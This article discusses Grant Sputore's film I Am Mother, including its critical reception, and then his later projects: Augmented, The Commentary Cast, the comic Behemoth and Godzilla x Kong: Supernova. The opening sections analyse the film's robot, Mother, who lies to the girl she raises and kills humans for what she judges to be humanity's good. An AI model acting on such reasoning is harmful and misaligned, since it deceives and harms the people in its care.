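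A fair amount in the film supports him. Mother is patient and attentive with Daughter, she is restoring the planet for people to live on, and she finally hands over the embryos when she could have kept them. When she calls herself a good mother and asks, "Have I ever done you harm?" (quoted on TruStory FM's page on the film), Daughter could honestly say no.

Mother killed Daughter's older sister for failing an exam, even though the girl was a human in her charge. Sputore also told Reed that Mother's style of parenting was to share as much information as possible and teach the child to analyse it. That may be true of books and old talk shows, but Mother lies to Daughter about the contamination, the extinction and the other children. Sputore was trying not to spoil the plot for Reed's audience, which may explain why he described Mother more kindly than the film does.

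Lahiff offers the best defence of Mother, telling Francisco that her intentions were ultimately for the good of humankind "as she saw it". With that qualification, the description works. Mother loves humanity as a species with a future, and individual people matter to her only as far as they serve it. Travis reads the film as an argument for the value of the unborn and notices how tenderly it presents the embryos, but says it is unknown whether the filmmakers intended that message. Mother does value the embryos, but she has exterminated nearly everyone already born, so her care for the unborn is hardly evidence that she thinks every life has intrinsic value.

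Green's 2016 draft also gave Mother a less selfless motive. In it, she tells Daughter that the failure of the human species was inevitable and that eventually she "would have been alone". A robot that remakes humanity partly for company is closer to the self-interested machines Sputore wanted to avoid. In the finished film, her explanation rests on saving humanity from itself, which fits his description better and is also more frightening. The machines in *The Terminator* attack people because they see them as a threat. Mother gets much the same result out of concern for people, so her lack of ill will would not have reassured them.

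### Objections to the film's ideas

A blog essay, *The anti-resolution of I Am Mother* (2019), criticizes Mother's plan to make people smarter and more ethical through classes and tests. Daughter studies Bentham, Comte and Kant, learns surgery and scores 98% in her last exam. The essay questions whether any of this solves humanity's problems, and argues that the ending shows how little such humanistic remedies can do.

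Sputore gave his best answer in the Wixson interview, where he said that exploring philosophy in a classroom is different from acting on it under duress, as Daughter must when The Woman arrives. If Looper is right that Mother planned the visit, then even Mother knew that written answers were not enough. This answers the complaint about exams but not the larger one, because one girl behaving well under pressure is poor evidence that 63,000 people raised the same way would live together any better than the humans before them. The film can leave that question open because its audience doesn't have to share Mother's confidence.

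DannyRoseG, a user of the review site DeBaser, criticizes the film more harshly, calling its premise a catastrophic misreading of what humans are. The reviewer argues that people are social animals and that a child raised without society would develop a pathology rather than virtue. The reviewer also finds the ending absurd because it treats the relentless work of raising many infants as a symbolic gesture.

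The filmmakers did think about isolation. Sputore told both Reed and Lines that Daughter watches talk shows because they let her meet people, and in Green's draft she asks as a small child why Mother made only one of her. Mother replies that mothers need time to learn. But the film treats Daughter's isolation as sad when it should treat it as a serious injury. She has never met another human, yet within a day or so of meeting a woman, she operates on her, judges her honesty and plans an escape with her. DannyRoseG is more convincing than the film on this point. The point about childcare is weaker, since Daughter has one baby in her arms at the end and can decide when to grow the next.

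DannyRoseG also objects that the film presents the ending as a triumph. Sputore's own reading is similar. He told Lines that he had left some mysteries for viewers to argue over, but that the ending was not particularly ambiguous to him because Daughter has become her own person and the Mother of the title. Looper thinks Daughter's independence is an illusion, because she believes she has defeated Mother but is about to raise the new humanity Mother wanted, just as Mother trained her to.

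Both readings can be true. Daughter has made up her own mind, and her decision happens to suit Mother. She also remains free only as long as Mother allows it, because shooting one robot leaves the others working. In Green's draft, Daughter asks how long she has before more robots come through the door, and Mother does not tell her.

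## What has Sputore done since I Am Mother?

Sputore has not released another feature as director since *I Am Mother*, although he had one lined up within months. In June 2019 he signed on to direct *Augmented*, a science-fiction thriller for Warner Bros. that seems never to have gone before a camera. He then produced films for other directors, hosted a podcast and co-wrote a comic. Legendary hired him in June 2024 to direct the film now called *Godzilla x Kong: Supernova*. In early December 2026 his projects stood as follows:

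| Project | Sputore's role | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Augmented* | Director | Announced in June 2019, no sign of filming |
| Unnamed television series | Received an offer in 2019 | No further news |
| *The Furnace* | Executive producer | Released in 2020 |
| *The Commentary Cast* | Podcast host | Launched in March 2021 |
| *We Bury the Dead* | Producer | Released, dated 2025 |
| *Behemoth* | Co-writer of the comic | Published in 2025 |
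| *Godzilla x Kong: Supernova* | Director | Filmed, due on 26 March 2027 |

### *Augmented*

*Augmented* began as a Mark Townend script that appeared on the 2016 Black List alongside Green's *Mother*. In August 2017, Business Standard's *Margot Robbie co-producing 'Augmented' with husband* reported that the script had sold for a six-figure sum. Robbie's company, LuckyChap Entertainment, and Di Novi Pictures were to produce the film for Warner Bros. The trade magazine IF describes the deal as an option, which would have given the studio only an exclusive right to buy the script within a set time.

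Townend set his script in a future where people improve their lives with technology implanted in their bodies. An anonymous hacker takes control of a successful criminal defence attorney, who struggles to stop him from using her to commit murders, according to Bloody Disgusting's *Margot Robbie Hijacks a Body in ‘Augmented’*. The villain is a person using the implants, unlike Mother, a machine with plans of its own.

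Sputore and Green planned to change that story. The project had stalled by the time Robbie hired them, and they pitched their own version to the studio's executives. While Green was reworking the script, Sputore told IF that they were doing a "drastic retooling" that kept the technology and the way it affects people. He did not say whether the attorney was still in it. Summaries of *Augmented* that repeat Townend's plot may therefore describe a version he had already abandoned.

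The success at Sundance helped, but his connection with Robbie seems to predate it. He told IF that he had first met her and her partners, Tom Ackerley and Josey McNamara, about a year earlier, which would have been some months before the premiere. They were visiting Perth, and his agency, WME, arranged the meeting. They asked what The Penguin Empire was developing and liked a romantic thriller that Stephen McCallum, Sputore's colleague from the commercials, was writing and planned to direct. The film was still in development in 2019.

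Sputore said he felt "excited and ready" for the move to a studio film, and *I Am Mother* had given him some reason for confidence. He had not decided where to shoot. He leaned towards the United States because much of the action takes place in Washington, DC, but he also saw advantages in Australia. IF reported that the shoot would probably take place the following year.

That year was 2020, and there is no sign that filming began then or later. No cast or release date was announced after the 2019 reports, and it was unclear even then whether Robbie would act in the film. In June 2024, Dark Horizons' *Grant Sputore To Helm Next "Godzilla x Kong"* still listed *I Am Mother* as his only film as director. The pandemic could explain why filming didn't start in 2020, but that is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the later years. No cancellation is on record either, so it is probably fairer to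 call *Augmented* dormant than dead.

Sputore told IF that he received a lot of science-fiction scripts after Sundance and that only one appealed to him, a television series from a "pinch yourself producer". He did not name the series or the producer, and his only television directing credit is still *Castaway*.

### Other people's films, a podcast and a comic

Sputore's next film credits were as executive producer of *The Furnace* (2020), which is set in the outback, and producer of *We Bury the Dead* (2025), which stars Daisy Ridley. His old classmate Zak Hilditch directed the second film, so the three friends have been working on each other's projects for more than twenty years.

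The two credits probably reflect different amounts of work. A producer usually sees a film through from development to delivery. An executive producer may do that too, but the title also goes to people who raised money, provided a company's backing or gave occasional advice. It is hard to tell from the credit alone what Sputore did on *The Furnace*.

In March 2021 he launched *The Commentary Cast*, a podcast with directors whose films came out in the streaming age. His guests have included Sam Hargrave, Mike Flanagan, Alexandre Aja, Gareth Evans, Michael Fimognari and Minhal Baig. The name recalls the directors' commentaries that used to come on DVDs, which films released straight to streaming usually lack. *I Am Mother* was itself released straight to streaming in Australia and the United States.

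Sputore wrote *Behemoth*, a comic, with Ryan Engle, whose screenwriting credits include the giant-monster film *Rampage* (2018). A monster swallows a bus, and the passengers have to survive in the monster's entrails. Dark Horse Comics published the four issues during 2025. The series is not a Godzilla spin-off, though it was announced in September 2024, three months after Legendary hired Sputore. Like *I Am Mother*, it confines a few people to a place they can't easily leave, but in a comic an elaborate setting adds no construction costs.

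*Behemoth* also gave Sputore a full writing credit, which he does not have on either of his features.

### How he got the Godzilla job

*Supernova* is the sixth film in the MonsterVerse, in which Godzilla, King Kong and other giant creatures called Titans share the world with humans. Legendary makes the films and Warner Bros. distributes them. The series began with *Godzilla* in 2014 and had taken more than $2.5 billion in cinemas by May 2025, according to TheWrap's *‘Godzilla x Kong’ Sequel Sets ‘Supernova’ Title as Production Commences*. Its biggest success was the fifth film, *Godzilla x Kong: The New Empire*, which Adam Wingard directed. It opened in March 2024 and earned about $568 million within three months.

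According to Hazra in *Warner Bros., Legendary's Next 'Monsterverse' Film Set for March 2027*, the next film took shape quickly. *The Hollywood Reporter* first reported in May 2024 that Dave Callaham would write it. Callaham had a story credit on the 2014 *Godzilla* and had since written for *Shang-Chi* and the animated *Spider-Man* films. A week later, the magazine reported that Wingard would not return because of "timing issues". It named Sputore as the new director on 6 June, and the film had a release date by the end of that month.

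Wingard had wanted to make a third film. *GODZILLA X KONG* (Cassidy, 2024) repeats a description of his exit as amicable, with a return still possible. That is believable because Wingard had another film to make, an action thriller called *Onslaught* for the company A24, though studios tend to describe every departure as amicable.

Sputore was a surprising choice to take over as director of the *Godzilla x Kong* follow-up. /Film's *The MonsterVerse Finds Godzilla X Kong Follow-Up Director In Grant Sputore* anticipated the question of who he was and noted that he had not directed another feature since *I Am Mother*. It nevertheless expressed delight at what he could do with a MonsterVerse budget, given what he had managed with a modest one.

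Legendary had taken a similar chance before. Cosmic Book News' *‘Godzilla x Kong’ Sequel Gets New Director With Grant Sputore* compares Sputore with Gareth Edwards, who was little known when he got the 2014 *Godzilla* after making the well-received science-fiction film *Monsters*. The comparison is good, except that Edwards was starting a series and Sputore has to follow its most successful film.

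On Instagram, Sputore made puns about the size of the news, thanked Legendary, and wrote that he had been "a giant monster fan for as long as I've been a fan of anything". That fits his earlier enthusiasm for the creatures of *Alien* and *Predator*.

### Filming in Queensland

The studios announced the title and the start of production in May 2025, but filming had begun by early April. Kaitlyn Dever, one of the actors, confirmed it at a premiere on 2 April, according to the fan encyclopedia Wikizilla. Screen Queensland, the state screen agency, officially announced it on 24 April in *Legendary Pictures returns to Queensland for the next ‘Monsterverse’ Blockbuster* (2025).

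The production was based at Village Roadshow Studios on the Gold Coast, where Legendary had already made three films in the series. In May it shot in Brisbane, which stood in for London, according to Wikizilla.

Queensland's arts minister said the shoot would employ over 400 people and bring about $93 million into the state. That figure isn't the film's budget, and governments have good reason to estimate generously when they have helped pay for a film. It still gives an idea of how much larger the production is than *I Am Mother*, which cost more than $10 million.

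Both films received public money, but on different terms. National and state agencies invested in *I Am Mother* as an Australian production. *Supernova* received the Location Offset, a federal incentive for productions that film in Australia, and support from Queensland and the City of Gold Coast. Screen Australia's *Upcoming Production Report* classes the film as foreign, although its director is Australian and it was shot in Australia.

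Dan Stevens returns as Trapper from *The New Empire*. The other announced actors are Dever, Jack O'Connell, Alycia Debnam-Carey, Matthew Modine, Delroy Lindo and Sam Neill, who has since died. Screen Queensland said the film would have several new human characters.

Sputore's crew had far more experience with blockbusters than he did. The production designer, Stefan Dechant, and the composer, Henry Jackman, had worked on *Kong: Skull Island*. Josh Schaeffer had edited *The New Empire*, and the costume designer, Ann Foley, had worked on *Godzilla vs. Kong*. The director of photography, Dan Mindel, had shot a *Star Wars* film, and the visual effects supervisor, Kelly Port, had worked on *Avengers: Endgame*. Hiring them was a sensible way for the studio to limit the risk of giving a blockbuster to someone who had directed only one feature. It may also make it harder to tell which parts of the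 film are his.

Green is the main link with *I Am Mother*. Screen Queensland and TheWrap credit him and Callaham with the screenplay draft that was current when filming began, although some announcements name only Callaham. Neither source explains how the two divided the work. With Green, Sputore kept his closest collaborator when he joined a series that already had established characters, history and box-office expectations.

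Sputore's actors had to respond to monsters that effects artists would add or finish later, because a full-size Godzilla would not fit on a sound stage. He had largely avoided this problem on *I Am Mother*, where Rugaard had a robot in front of her to act with. His work in commercials, especially "Break the Barrier", was useful preparation.

### What is known before the release

The studios plan to release *Supernova* in cinemas on 26 March 2027, almost exactly three years after *The New Empire*. TheWrap gives the date as 26 May, probably by mistake, since the studios announced March. In the official description, Godzilla and Kong face a "cataclysmic world-ending threat".

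ComicBookMovie.com's *Godzilla x Kong* (2026) reported in August that test screenings had taken place earlier in the year, and that unofficial details from them suggested a more serious film. This would be a clear change from Wingard's films, which /Film enjoyed for their silliness. But studios hold test screenings to find out what to change, so second-hand descriptions of an early cut are weak evidence about the finished film. The main plot rumour is that the villain will be SpaceGodzilla, a crystal-covered clone from a 1994 Japanese film. Thompson's *Godzilla X Kong* (2026) traces this rumour to a Writers Guild listing and a promotional display.

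The display was at CCXP, a fan convention in Brazil, and included a countdown due to end on Sunday, 6 December 2026. Thompson wrote that everyone suspected the first official teaser would appear then. The studios had already released a brief video in May 2025 to announce the title, so the teaser would presumably be the first to show much of the film.

A short teaser and some promotional art had leaked by 4 December, Cassidy reported in *Godzilla X Kong* (2026). On the afternoon of 6 December, *Godzilla x Kong* (2026), from the Italian news aggregator Zazoom, was still relaying what visitors could learn from the Warner Bros. stand and did not mention an official teaser.
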